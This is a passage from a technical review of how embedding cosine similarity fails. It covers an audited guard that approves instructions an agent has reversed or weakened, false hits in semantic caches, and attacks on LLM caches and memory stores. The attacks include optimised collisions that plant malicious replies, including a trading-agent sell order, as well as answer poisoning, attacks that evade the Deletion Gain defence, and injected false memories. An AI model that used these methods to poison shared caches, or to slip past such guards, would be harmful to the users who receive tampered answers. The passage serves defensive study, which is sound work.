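The guard approved all 56 edits, so its balanced accuracy was exactly 0.5. Even the lowest score was 0.23 above the threshold, so no edit came close to being rejected. A rewrite about a completely different subject might have scored below the threshold, but the test included none, so Frias goes slightly too far in describing the threshold as unreachable by construction.

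Even that may not be certain, because some encoders give unrelated texts high scores. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) reports that random pairs of queries averaged a cosine similarity of 0.69 to 0.76 with the encoder gte-base and about 0 with MiniLM. A guard that used gte-base with a threshold of 0.60 would accept most pairs of unrelated queries. The audited guard used a different encoder, nomic-embed-text-v1.5.

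Raising the threshold would not have fixed the guard, because it tended to score broken instructions higher than faithful ones. Frias chose the best threshold for each set using the same texts it was then tested on, and balanced accuracy still reached only 0.573 on the first set and 0.550 on the second. With faithful rewrites as the positive cases, AUROC was 0.285 on the first set and 0.267 on the second, which means the broken instruction scored higher in about 73% of comparisons in the second set. The 95% confidence interval for the second set (0.110 to 0.438) excludes 0.5, the value expected by chance, but the interval for the smaller first set does not.

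### Weakened obligations and changed quantities

The AUROCs for separate types of edit show where the ranking was worst:

| Edit | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation ("must" becomes "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

In the first set, every instruction with a weakened obligation scored closer to its original than any faithful rewrite did. These edits are easy to overlook, but an agent told it "should" get approval before deleting a file may skip the approval, and a dose changed from 5 mg to 50 mg is ten times too large.

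Negation, the main subject of the earlier encoder tests, came out near chance. The guard still approved all the negated instructions, but its tendency to score altered instructions above faithful rewrites was weaker for negation than for weakened obligations. Each type had only a few examples, so the exact order of the four is uncertain, but the gap between the first two and the last two appears in both sets. A developer who tested a guard only by adding "not" to instructions would miss the worst cases.

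### How word overlap distorts the comparison

People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two and restate it by replacing most of the words. In the texts Frias used to study this pattern, a natural reversal had a token-Jaccard overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and a full restatement about 0.06. Cosine similarity rises with overlap, so if a test compares natural reversals with full restatements, the restatements could score low because of their new wording, and their scores could have little to do with how the encoder handles the reversed decision. Overlap is a confounder here because it differs between the two groups along with the property under test.

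Frias ran this naive comparison to see how misleading it could be. The two tasks were to decide whether two hypotheses are distinct and whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Each task had ten reversals with high overlap and ten restatements with low overlap. Frias scored them with nine configurations of seven encoder models, which gave 18 combinations of configuration and task.

In 13 of the 18, the AUROC was exactly 0.000, because all ten reversals scored higher than all ten restatements. In the other five it was at most 0.040, or 4 correct comparisons out of 100. Random labelling would have about a 0.002 probability of producing a separation as complete as 0.000, even allowing for reversals and restatements sharing the same originals. But a program that only counted shared words would also have scored close to 0, so the result doesn't show that the encoders failed to register the reversals.

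Frias also overlooked the effect of overlap at first. In an early comparison, reversals moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times less than restatements did, in all 180 cases, and Frias treated this as a main finding for a while. With overlap held constant, reversals moved the embedding further than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons. Frias suggests that the same confounder helps explain older results, including those of Blagec and colleagues on biomedical sentences.

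The naive comparison is still useful because a deployed filter receives rewrites that no one has matched for wording. If reversals keep most of the original words and faithful rewrites use new ones, the filter will rank them about as badly as the naive test indicates, however well its encoder does under fairer conditions. How closely real rewrites follow this pattern is uncertain. The faithful rewrites in the guard's own first set had an average overlap of 0.33, well above 0.06, and the guard's AUROC on that set was poor but far from zero.

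### Testing the decision and the wording separately

To separate the two influences, Frias built a 2 × 2 design with four variants of each original instruction. Two variants keep the decision and two reverse it. In each pair, one variant shares most of the original's words and the other shares few. The table illustrates the design with an invented instruction, "Close the valve before starting the pump", and invented cosines.

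| Variant | Decision | Overlap | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shut the valve before starting the pump" | Same | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| "Open the valve before starting the pump" | Opposite | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| "Nothing may run until someone has shut the inlet" | Same | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| "Leave the inlet flowing when you switch everything on" | Opposite | 0.07 | 0.74 |

The naive test compares the second row, a reversal that scores 0.93, with the third, a faithful restatement that scores 0.80, so the encoder appears to rank them backwards. When overlap is equal, the faithful version scores higher both times (0.97 against 0.93, and 0.80 against 0.74). The naive AUROC here is therefore 0, while the AUROC within each level of overlap is 1.

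Frias's corpus had ten originals for each of the two tasks, making 80 pairs of an original and a variant. An earlier, hand-written corpus had failed a matching check because average overlap at the same nominal level was 0.721 in one group and 0.520 in the other. For the final corpus, Frias generated variants matched for each original without running any encoder, so encoder scores could not influence the selection.

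This tests what psychologists call discriminant validity. Li and colleagues recommend such tests for any quantity that researchers derive from embeddings, to check that it is distinct from nuisances such as topic or style. In Frias's case, the nuisance is shared wording.

Cosine similarity closely tracked wording. With the decision held constant, all nine configurations separated high from low overlap in wording with an AUROC of 0.975 to 1.000. The two levels were deliberately far apart, and the AUROC fell to 0.62 to 0.93 when the difference in overlap was smaller.

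The results for the decision varied much more. With overlap held constant, the AUROC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815 across the nine configurations, on the same corpus that produced the near-zero naive results. The median was 0.740 for the hypotheses and 0.728 for the constraints. The guard's configuration scored 0.535 for the hypotheses and 0.440 for the constraints, about the same as guessing. Its system shortens each embedding to 256 numbers to save space. Restoring the full length gave 0.490 and 0.550, so the shortening alone doesn't explain the failure.

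The best encoders did considerably better. Frias compared total reversals with paraphrases at an overlap of about 0.72, as in the first two rows of the valve example. The encoder bge reached an AUROC of 0.900 on the hypotheses and 0.790 on the constraints, while mxbai reached 0.895 and 0.820. These figures are imprecise because each group had only ten pairs, and the confidence interval for the 0.900 runs from 0.73 to 1.00. Eight of the 18 combinations of configuration and task were clearly above chance. This agrees with Cao's finding that some encoders keep usable information about negation.

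A larger test, in Deng's *Computation Over Geometry* (2026), gave less encouraging results. Deng scored 900 English sentence pairs with 19 encoders, including several from the bge family. The pairs came from PAWS, a dataset whose false paraphrases keep most of the original words, and Deng selected them so that true and false paraphrases had equal overlap. Most encoders had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best reached 0.70.

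The two studies test different edits, which may account for much of the gap. Frias's closest reversals replace a word, as in "close" and "open". PAWS often rearranges the same words, as in "The nurse called the doctor" and "The doctor called the nurse". An embedding may register a new word more easily than a new order. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a paraphrase with a distractor that shares many words with the original but changes its meaning. Errors caused by shared words appeared throughout the layers of the tested models, and training aimed at improving the distances between embeddings did not remove them. An AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 is therefore promising for two encoders on one small corpus, but it gives little reason to expect the same result for other kinds of edit.

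### Thresholds in common software

An encoder can rank texts well at each level of overlap and still be hard to use in a filter, because the best threshold changes with the level. In the valve example, the right threshold lies between 0.93 and 0.97 for variants with high overlap and between 0.74 and 0.80 for those with low overlap, so no single value classifies all four variants correctly. In Frias's data, the best thresholds for the two levels differed by 0.11 to 0.56 (median 0.264). Using one threshold for both levels lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15 compared with using the best threshold for each.

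Frias then tried thresholds of 0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95, each taken from installed software or a vendor's advice, with nine configurations and two tasks, for a total of 90 combinations. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525. A threshold of 0.30 accepts nearly any pair of texts about the same subject and so yields about 0.5, which explains some of the poor results. But even the highest figure, 0.700, is low for a component that decides whether an instruction has changed.

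Two widely used components made consequential errors at their default settings. One is LlamaIndex's answer evaluator, which compares a system's answer with a reference answer. On Frias's texts, it accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder.

The developers warn users about this on the component's documentation page, LlamaIndex's *Embedding Similarity Evaluator*. The page explains that embedding similarity mainly captures relevance and that a high score does not guarantee a correct answer. In its example, the answer "The sky is yellow" scores 0.918 against the reference "The sky is blue" and passes. The example uses a threshold of 0.6, but the score would also pass the default of 0.8. A developer who reads only the component's name and pass-or-fail output could easily miss this limitation.

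The second component, LangChain's *EmbeddingsRedundantFilter*, removes near-duplicates from a set of documents. In Frias's tests, when two documents disagreed, it dropped one of them 20% to 90% of the time, again depending on the encoder.

Frias ran both components on the audit's own texts, so the rates do not describe any particular application built with them. Frias also read developers' test suites for four such components. None of the suites contained a pair of texts with similar wording and opposite decisions, so a component could pass all its tests and still have this fault.

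### Three repairs that failed

Frias tried three repairs. The most obvious was to keep the guard's design and substitute a better encoder, mxbai, one of the two that had done well at equal overlap. The second repair corrected the cosine for shared wording, and the third replaced the cosine with an NLI model. For the first two, Frias wrote down predictions and pass marks in advance, fitted all settings on the 2 × 2 corpus, and then tested those settings unchanged on the guard's two sets. The NLI result came from an earlier run.

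| Repair | First set | Second, held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Better encoder (mxbai) | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Correction for overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| NLI model (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

A score of 0.5 is chance in every row. As Frias had predicted, the better encoder failed on both sets, because the guard's texts differ in how many words they share with the original. An encoder can rate a paraphrase as closer to the original than a reversal when both share 72% of their words with it, but still rate the reversal as closer when the paraphrase shares far fewer.

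The correction for overlap was a more serious attempt. It used logistic regression, which estimates the probability that two texts agree from their cosine and their token-Jaccard overlap *J*:

P(same decision) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b*₀ + *b*₁ cos + *b*₂ *J*)))

The fitted numbers *b*₀, *b*₁ and *b*₂ determine how much each input counts. If *b*₂ is negative, texts that share more words need a higher cosine to pass. In the valve example, such a rule could require a cosine of about 0.95 at an overlap of 0.71 and about 0.77 at an overlap of 0.07, which would classify all four variants correctly.

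Frias had predicted that this repair would score at least 0.70 on the held-out set, but it scored 0.533, down from 0.750 on the first set. In the first set, the faithful rewrites had an overlap of 0.11 to 0.50, mostly below that of the broken instructions, which averaged about 0.65. In the held-out set, the overlap of faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. The relation between wording and meaning had changed with the writing session, so a rule that relied on it no longer worked. A team that tested the repair only on its own examples would probably have adopted it.

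The NLI model's score also fell, from 0.831 to 0.533. The second score has a confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.71, so the model may do somewhat better or worse than chance. This result comes from one NLI model tested on 40 texts, so it is weak evidence against NLI models in general.

A drift detector with a different design also depended on how its texts were phrased. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) compares users' prompts with short descriptions of good and bad agent behaviour. At first these descriptions were maxims such as "verify before claiming done", and the detector's AUROC was 0.51. Rewriting them to read more like users' prompts raised it to 0.79 with no other change. The same encoder can thus look useless or fairly good depending on phrasing, which is a reason to test a detector on texts by several writers.

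Changing the formula for distance can also have no effect at all. Frias examined a pipeline that moved finished embeddings into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that works well for hierarchies when a model trains in it from the start. For two embeddings *u* and *v* of length 1, and a curvature *c*, the new distance is

*d* = (1/√*c*) arcosh(1 + ½ sinh²(2√*c*) ‖*u* − *v*‖²)

For vectors of length 1, ‖*u* − *v*‖² equals 2 − 2 cos(*u*, *v*). The distance therefore shrinks as the cosine grows, so replacing one with the other leaves every ranking unchanged, as does Tacheny's conversion.

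### What remains to be checked, and what might work

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* is a single-author preprint that audits one guard in one system. One language model under one operator generated the test texts, most of them short instructions about software or clinical work. Frias did not draw them from the guard's real traffic, so the result of 0 out of 56 does not show how often an agent reverses an instruction in practice, or whether any reversal the guard approved caused harm.

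A single annotator labelled the texts. Most people would agree that "administer" reverses "withhold", but they might disagree about whether changing "must" to "should" breaks a particular instruction, and that is one of the guard's worst categories. Language-model agents reviewed the main claims and overturned some, but Frias reports that no human has replicated the results. The corpus and code are public, so other researchers can rerun the tests or relabel the pairs.

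Frias suggests two approaches but tests neither. A developer could use cosine similarity only to detect changes in wording, which it does well, or add a model that processes both texts together and use it only for the types of edit it has been shown to catch.

Deng's experiments support the second idea. Deng gave a language model both sentences in a single input and trained a linear classifier on the model's internal state at the last token. Across several models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the classifier distinguished true from false paraphrases with an AUROC of about 0.90 to 0.96. Its performance fell to chance when Deng replaced the second sentence with a random one. When the model processed the sentences separately, a similar classifier stayed near chance even though it received both resulting vectors.

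Training an encoder directly on the task also worked, but made it worse at other tasks. Three encoders that Deng trained on PAWS reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.93 on it, but their correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.87–0.90 to about 0.61, and they became worse at recognising duplicate Quora questions. The encoders trained on NevIR had similarly become worse at ordinary search.

Deng also tried joint reading as a second step after an ordinary similarity search, in a store of 2,222 sentences. For some queries, the store held both the right entry and a near-copy with a different meaning. Cosine similarity alone chose the right entry for 47% of these queries, and combining it with the joint score raised this to 90%. For other queries, the store held only a misleading near-copy. Cosine similarity alone wrongly returned an answer for 99% of these, and the combination still did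 so for 55%.

Reading both texts together is also not enough if the model was trained for a different task. Of the six ready-made cross-encoders in Deng's comparison, three from the bge family scored 0.89 to 0.94. The other three, trained to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query, scored 0.55 to 0.64, no better than the encoders that read each sentence alone.

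## Semantic caches that return the wrong answer

When Deng's store of sentences contained a misleading near-copy of the right entry but not the entry itself, cosine similarity almost always returned the near-copy. A semantic cache can make the same mistake, and the wrong answer goes straight to the user because no language model checks the saved answer against the new query.

### How a cache stores and reuses an answer

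Zihan Zhang and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, a preprint from September 2026. Each entry has three parts: an earlier query (the key, *k*), the embedding of that key, and the answer *y* that the model gave. When a new query *q* arrives, the cache takes these steps:

1. It computes the embedding of *q* with the same encoder.
2. It finds the stored key with the closest embedding.
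3. If cos(*k*, *q*) is at least the threshold τ, it returns *y*. This is a hit.
4. Otherwise the model answers *q*, and the cache saves *q*, its embedding and the new answer as another entry. This is a miss.

The cache decides whether to reuse a stored answer by comparing the new query with the old one, without considering the answer itself. Zihan Zhang and colleagues call a hit valid if the stored answer fully satisfies the new query, including the facts it asks for, its constraints and its instructions. A hit can be invalid because the stored answer was wrong from the start, as in the Matterhorn case, or because it suited the old query but doesn't suit the new one.

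Suppose a cache holds the key "What is a good recipe for banana bread?" and a recipe that uses two eggs. Two new queries arrive, with invented cosines:

| New query | Cosine with the key | Is the stored recipe valid? |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I make nice banana bread?" | 0.93 | Yes |
| "What is a good recipe for banana bread without eggs?" | 0.96 | No |

The egg-free query copies the key and adds one constraint, which moves its embedding only a little, for the reasons shown in the encoder tests. A threshold of 0.90 admits both the egg-free query and the valid one, 0.95 admits only the egg-free query, and 0.97 admits neither. Zihan Zhang and colleagues argue that no threshold can admit a valid query and reject an invalid one that scores as high or higher.

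Whether a cached answer is valid for a similar question also depends on which of the two questions was cached. A cached egg-free recipe would satisfy most people who asked for any good banana bread, but a cached recipe with eggs wouldn't satisfy someone who asked for one without. The cosine similarity between the two questions is the same either way, so a single threshold must accept both reuses or reject both.

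### Errors without an attacker

Developers who wanted to build better caches made the first measurements of these errors. In *MeanCache*, Gill, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) compared their cache with GPTCache, a widely used open-source one. They sent each cache 1,000 queries, of which 300 repeated a stored query and 700 did not. GPTCache wrongly returned a stored answer for 233 of the 700 (33%), and MeanCache did so for 89 (13%). These errors made up nearly half of GPTCache's hits.

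GPTCache ran with its recommended threshold of 0.7. MeanCache used a different encoder, which Gill and colleagues had trained further on duplicate queries, and a tuned threshold of 0.83. MeanCache had a lower error rate, but it detected 78% of the true repeats, against 85% for GPTCache.

Gill and colleagues also tested follow-up queries. A user asks for a line drawn in Python and then writes "Change the color to red". Later the user asks for a circle and writes the same follow-up. The two follow-ups can match word for word and still need different code, but an ordinary cache doesn't compare the requests that came before them. Of 100 queries that should have gone to the model, GPTCache answered 54 from its store. MeanCache answered 3, because it also compares the embeddings of the preceding conversations. GPT-4 wrote the queries for this test, so the rates may differ for real conversations.

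Gill and colleagues describe the harm of a false hit as the inconvenience of sending the query again. That assumes the user notices the error. Someone who wants an egg-free recipe will probably notice eggs in the ingredients, but someone who asks when an event happened may not recognise a wrong date.

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *InstCache*, ran GPTCache on English queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They asked the language model DeepSeek V3 whether the two queries in each hit would have similar answers. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

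| Threshold | Queries answered from the cache | Mismatched share of hits | Mismatched hits, as a share of all queries | Matching hits, as a share of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 22.0% | 29.9% | 6.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.95 | 17.7% | 33.6% | 5.9% | 11.7% |

Raising the threshold removed 3.7 percentage points of correct hits and only 0.6 points of wrong ones, so a larger share of the remaining hits was wrong. An operator who raised the threshold in response to complaints would have lost savings and gained almost no accuracy.

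In several of the mismatches that Zou and colleagues list, the two requests differ in a single detail. A request for a calculator in Python and then JavaScript matched an earlier request for one in Python alone, and a question about Alan Turing's views on consciousness matched one about Hugh Everett's. The rates are approximate because they depend on one small encoder and on a language model's yes-or-no judgments.

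### How far the scores of right and wrong hits overlap

*Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) indicates that valid hits don't consistently score higher than invalid ones, so a well-chosen threshold isn't enough to solve the problem. The team tested nine encoders on 74,265 pairs of sentences, 45% of which had the same meaning. Most of the team works at Redis, which sells semantic caching.

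As an operator lowers the threshold, the cache answers a growing share *c* of the queries. Baral and colleagues computed the precision, meaning the share of hits that are correct, at every value of *c* from 0 to 1 and took the average. A perfect score would keep precision at 1 until the cache had answered the 45% of queries that have a match. After that every further hit would be wrong, and precision would fall to 0.45/*c*. The best possible average is therefore

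0.45 + ∫ (0.45/*c*) d*c* = 0.45 × (1 − ln 0.45) ≈ 0.81,

with the integral running from 0.45 to 1. The nine encoders scored between 0.354 and 0.445, and the best of them was one that the team had trained for caching.

This evidence of overlap is indirect, because an encoder also loses points when it retrieves the wrong sentence from the store, and the measure counts a hit as wrong even if the cache returns a suitable sentence that isn't the designated match. Rescaling the scores, as Tacheny did, would not change the result.

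Adding a second, slower model to rescore the candidates did not reliably help. Baral and colleagues tried ten such models on the 50 closest candidates for each query, and none improved on the best encoder. Six read the query together with each candidate, and four compared the two texts word by word. Two of the team's own models had ranked the designated pairs well in an ordinary offline test, but scored only 0.290 and 0.171 when they had to choose an entry and decide whether to return it. Reading the query and candidate together helped in Deng's experiments, but in both studies the result depended on the training task.

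Zihan Zhang and colleagues provide more direct figures from three public collections of prompts. They replayed the prompts in order with the e5 encoder and a similarity threshold of 0.90. They counted a hit as valid if the collection's labels placed both prompts in the same group.

| Collection | Valid share of hits |
|---|---|
| LMArena (chat prompts) | 15.8% |
| Search queries | 14.2% |
| Classification prompts | 53.3% |

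More than four in five hits were invalid in the first two collections, even though nobody had attacked the cache. The threshold of 0.90 may be too permissive for this encoder, and a different threshold would give different rates. Zihan Zhang and colleagues also cite two earlier studies of ordinary traffic in which correct and incorrect hits had overlapping similarity scores.

### Collisions made with optimised text

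An attacker can cause false hits deliberately. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhixiang Zhang, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) studies such collisions. Three of its authors also worked on *Similarity Is Not Validity*.

Zhixiang Zhang and colleagues compare a cache's embedding to a hash, a short code computed from a longer text. A secure hash changes unpredictably when one character of the text changes, which makes it hard to find two texts with the same code. A semantic cache has to match paraphrases, so its embeddings must stay similar when the wording changes, and an attacker can exploit this tolerance to create false matches.

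They state a lower bound on the rate of false hits. Let *p* be a random incoming query and *p*_c a cached query with its stored answer. Let *B* be the set of queries for which that answer would be wrong, and *h* the probability that *p* matches *p*_c. Then

Pr[*p* ∈ *B* | *p* matches *p*_c] ≥ 1 − Pr[*p* ∉ *B*] / *h*

The bound follows because correct hits can't outnumber the queries for which the answer is correct. If the answer is correct for 2% of queries but the cache returns it for 5%, at least 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 60% of those hits are wrong. If the cache returns it for 2% or fewer, the bound is zero or negative and gives no information. The bound holds for any matching rule, including one that uses no embeddings, so the evidence that semantic caches in particular are vulnerable comes from the experiments.

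In the threat model, many users share one cache. The attacker can send queries, read the replies and measure how long they take, since a hit is usually faster than a miss. The attacker can't inspect the encoder, learn the threshold or edit stored entries. The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker picks a question that a victim is likely to ask.
2. A search program appends words to a malicious prompt until its embedding lies close to that question's, using a publicly available encoder as a stand-in for the hidden one.
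3. The attacker sends the result to the service, which stores it with the model's reply.
4. The victim asks the question and receives that reply.

Zhixiang Zhang and colleagues tested an attack on 50 questions from a public dataset, with a similarity threshold of 0.8. The victim's question matched the planted entry 86.9% of the time in an ordinary semantic cache and 85.8% of the time in a variant that reuses the model's intermediate computations instead of its final answer. The returned response showed the malicious behaviour somewhat less often, in 81.1% of cases with the ordinary cache and 83.0% with the variant, because the model sometimes refused the malicious prompt before the cache stored its reply.

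These figures apply to cases where the attacker chose a question in advance and the victim then sent the same question, so they don't mean that an attacker could hijack 86% of a service's traffic. The attack also worked on commercial services under the same conditions, with hit rates of 80.6% on AWS Bedrock and 88.3% on Microsoft Azure. When the stand-in encoder differed from the real one, hit rates ranged from about 50% to 87%, depending on the pair of encoders.

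The consequences can be worse when the cache serves an agent. In a demonstration with a trading agent, the attacker planted a response containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When a victim asked about market news, the cache returned that response, and the order ran from the victim's account.

Zhixiang Zhang and colleagues built these response-hijacking collisions with machine-optimised text. The malicious prompt and the victim's question had different subjects, but the appended words brought their embeddings together. These collisions are more like those of Song and colleagues than like a reversed instruction. They show that an attacker can manipulate the similarity score, but they are not hidden contradictions, because anyone comparing the two queries would see at once that they differ.

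### Collisions that keep the question and add a wrong answer

Zihan Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks that keep the victim's question recognisable. The attacker asks the question and adds text that steers the model towards a wrong answer. The cache stores the question, the added text and the wrong answer together. When a later user asks the plain question, it matches the entry because most of the entry's text rewords that question.

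They used two sets of these attacks. Semantic cache poisoning, which comes from earlier research, appends a wrong answer to a question. Constrained answer poisoning, which they developed, keeps the whole text about as long as an ordinary question and sometimes blends the addition into a single clause so that no suspicious ending stands out. For comparison, they also ran the machine-optimised collisions from the January study. Each set had about 800 entries, and the threshold was 0.90.

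| Attack | How the text collides | Success with no defence | Entries blocked by a stricter cosine threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained answer poisoning | Question reworded to include a wrong answer | 30.0% | 24.0% |
| Semantic cache poisoning | Question with a wrong answer appended | 80.2% | 37.2% |
| Optimised collision | Machine-chosen words | 91.6% | 95.5% |

The stricter threshold in the last column rejects about 5% of legitimate hits. It stops nearly all the optimised collisions but misses most of the entries that keep the question, because their questions really do have the same meaning. A check for improbable wording blocked 42.5% of the optimised collisions and fewer than 5% of the entries in each of the other sets.

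Many entries in the first two sets contain no false claim but instruct the model to give a particular answer, which makes them closer to prompt injection. The clearest added claims are in the part of semantic cache poisoning that supplies a made-up passage as context for the question. Those attacks succeeded 89.8% of the time without a defence. They combine a hidden contradiction with a false premise because the key looks like the user's question but contains an untrue statement that the user never made.

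An attack's success depends as much on whether the addition makes the model answer wrongly as on the similarity score. With e5, 96.4% of the constrained entries scored above the threshold, but only 30.0% of the attacks succeeded, mostly because the model didn't give the wrong answer. The model, Qwen3-8B, is small, and a stronger one might correct more of the false answers before they entered the cache.

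### A defence that deletes parts of the stored query

The defence in *Similarity Is Not Validity* exploits the fact that these entries contain more than the question. If a stored key consists of the user's question plus an addition, deleting the addition should make the rest more similar to the user's query. Deleting part of an honest paraphrase should usually make it less similar. The defence therefore tries many shortened versions *s* of the key and computes what its designers call Deletion Gain:

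DG(*k*, *q*) = maxₛ cos(*s*, *q*) − cos(*k*, *q*)

In one example, a user asks when a man died, and the stored key is the same question with a wrong year attached. Removing the year raises the key's cosine similarity to the query from 0.974 to 0.996. This gain of 0.022 is well above the limit of about 0.003 used in this case.

The search doesn't have to find the exact boundary between question and addition. Let *r* be the plain question inside the key, and let γ be the amount by which cos(*r*, *q*) exceeds cos(*k*, *q*). If some shortened version lies within a distance ε of *r*, after scaling both embeddings to length 1, then

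DG(*k*, *q*) ≥ γ − ε

because moving a vector by ε changes its cosine with *q* by at most ε. The margins are narrow, however. The median γ was 0.034 for semantic cache poisoning and 0.019 for the constrained attacks in which the addition follows the question. The defence divides each key into four equal parts, and separately into two-word parts, and tests every unbroken run of parts.

Deleting harmless text also produces a gain. In another example, deleting "Please tell me" from a stored question raised its cosine similarity from 0.939 to 0.986, a larger increase than deleting the wrong year produced. A second test, the Answer Check, checks for two signs that the deleted text influenced the stored answer. One is that the deleted text and the answer share words that are missing from the new query. The other is that the deletion makes the stored question less similar to the answer. The cache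 rejects a hit only if the Deletion Gain is large enough and at least one of these signs is present.

Both parts are necessary. On keys with a harmless instruction, Deletion Gain alone rejected 48% to 94% of valid hits, and adding the Answer Check reduced this to 6% to 13%. With limits set to reject about 5% of ordinary valid hits, the full defence gave these results:

| Attack | Entries blocked | Success without the defence | Success with it |
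|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained answer poisoning | 82.0% | 30.0% | 0.6% |
| Semantic cache poisoning | 95.6% | 80.2% | 2.6% |
| Optimised collision | 98.2% | 91.6% | 1.4% |

Constrained attacks succeeded even less often than the block rate implies, because many of the entries that got through held a correct answer. The defence's block rate on constrained entries ranged from 70.5% to 82.0% across four encoders. On questions from Quora, it blocked 65%, compared with 51% for a stricter cosine threshold.

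The strongest alternative in the main comparison was a language model that judged each hit from the stored key and the new query. It blocked 72.3% of the constrained entries but took 4.4 seconds per hit, which defeats much of the purpose of a cache. The judge did worse when it was also shown the stored answer. All ten of its votes then flagged 30.1% of legitimate entries, so no setting could both block attacks and keep false alarms near 5%.

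Zihan Zhang and colleagues used the constrained attacks to test whether e5's embeddings had lost the information needed to judge a hit. A classifier trained only on the embeddings of the two queries blocked 61.5% of the poisoned hits. Adding the answer's embedding raised this to 76.3%, and a classifier given only the Deletion Gain and the two Answer Check measures blocked 96.7%. These results are consistent with the embeddings having lost some of the information, although a different classifier might have extracted more from them.

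### Lost hits and remaining errors

The defence adds only about 0.02 to 0.12 milliseconds per hit, because the cache embeds the shortened keys when it first stores an entry. Its main drawback is that the cache answers fewer queries. In a replay, the share of queries that GPTCache answered from its store fell from 100% to 92.6% with the defence, and the share of users who received a poisoned answer fell from 0.4% to zero. The defence rejected roughly 18 hits for each poisoned answer it stopped, but a rejected hit only means that the model has to answer the query.

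On the three collections without attacks, the defence rejected 5.0% to 5.9% of valid hits. The share of invalid hits it rejected can be estimated from the published figures. On LMArena it rejected 30.6% of all hits, and valid hits account for less than one percentage point of that, so it rejected about 35% of the invalid hits. The same calculation gives about 9% for the classification prompts and 3% for the search queries, so the defence leaves most accidental errors in place.

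One reason is that the defence looks for extra text in the stored key, but in the banana bread case the extra constraint is in the new query. Deleting part of the stored question, "What is a good recipe for banana bread?", would probably make it less similar to the egg-free query, so the check would find nothing wrong and the user would receive a recipe with eggs.

Attackers who know the defence can evade it more often than they can make the model give the wrong answer they want. In one test, a language model wrote attacks with full knowledge of the rules and limits, and was given the Deletion Gain of its earlier attempts. For about two thirds of 200 target questions, at least one attempt matched the target and passed the check. But the attacks produced the exact wrong answer intended for only 2.5% of the questions, compared with 26.2% without the defence, because text that blended in well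 enough to pass rarely misled the model. The attacker had only two rounds, and the share of passing attempts that worked rose from 0.7% in the first to 1.65% in the second, so an attacker with more rounds might do better.

Knowing the victim's exact wording helps an attacker more. An attacker who knew it and could optimise the text directly against the check succeeded on 8.7% of targets, down from 58.7% without the defence.

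Other attacks fall outside the defence's assumptions. Some services build the key from only the last message of a conversation, so an attacker can put the misleading text in an earlier message, which the defence doesn't check. An attacker can also ask a plain question that the model already gets wrong. The key then contains nothing to delete, and the cache returns the model's wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question.

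Giving each user a separate cache stops one user from poisoning another's answers. Zhixiang Zhang and colleagues warn that this reduces reuse and stores many near-identical entries. The loss may be tolerable for some services. Gill and colleagues examined about 27,000 queries from 20 regular ChatGPT users and found that, on average, 31% of a user's queries closely resembled one of that user's earlier queries. But if a user asks for a banana bread recipe and later asks for one without eggs, a private cache can still return the recipe with eggs.

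## Contradictory memories and retrieved documents

A system that retrieves memories or documents, unlike a semantic cache, lets the model read them before it answers, so the model may notice that two of them disagree. They can easily disagree, because a search that finds a true text will usually also find a false text with a similar embedding.

### Why a search returns both texts

Top-*k* retrieval gives the model the *k* stored texts with the highest cosine similarity to the query *q*. Suppose an assistant has stored four facts about a user who now asks, "Which antibiotics should I avoid?" The cosines in this example are invented.

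| Stored memory | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|
| "The user is allergic to penicillin" | 0.78 |
| "The user is not allergic to penicillin" | 0.77 |
| "The user had a sinus infection in March" | 0.55 |
| "The user's sister is a pharmacist" | 0.41 |

With *k* = 2, the model receives both statements about penicillin and has to choose between them. With *k* = 1, it receives only the higher-ranked one. The scores differ by 0.01, so a slightly different question could reverse the order.

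The two statements score alike because their embeddings are close to each other. If a true text *m* and a false text *m*′ have a cosine similarity of σ, then for any query

|cos(*q*, *m*) − cos(*q*, *m*′)| ≤ √(2 − 2σ)

The right-hand side is the distance between the two embeddings after scaling both to length 1. For σ = 0.96, about the score of the study-drug pair, the limit is 0.28. The gap reaches that limit only if the query's embedding points exactly along the difference between the two scaled embeddings. Most queries are about the subject the texts share, so the gap is usually smaller and the search tends to return both texts.

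### False memories of a conversation

Many assistants save facts from earlier conversations in a memory store and retrieve them later. *ER-MIA* (Piehl, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker adds false memories to this store. The attacker can't inspect the model, the store or the retrieved memories, and can only send ordinary messages. Some of these messages enter the store because a language model decides what to remember without asking the user.

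In the first of two settings, the attacker has seen the past conversation but doesn't know what the user will ask next. The attacker writes false counterparts to the true memories, and each false memory *m*′ must satisfy

cos(*m*, *m*′) ≥ σₛ for at least one true memory *m*

This condition makes it likely that a question about *m* will also retrieve *m*′. Piehl and colleagues give no value for the threshold σₛ.

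The experiments covered eight kinds of false memory in three families. The first is mostly instructions to deny or ignore a subject, the second changes facts, and the third is meaningless text made by misspelling or shuffling the words of a true memory. The questions came from LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations spread over many sessions. Two memory systems, A-mem and Mem0, each retrieved ten memories per question for Llama 3.2, a small model with three billion parameters. The score was F1, which measures an answer's word overlap with the reference answer.

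| False memory | Family | Change in F1, A-mem | Change in F1, Mem0 |
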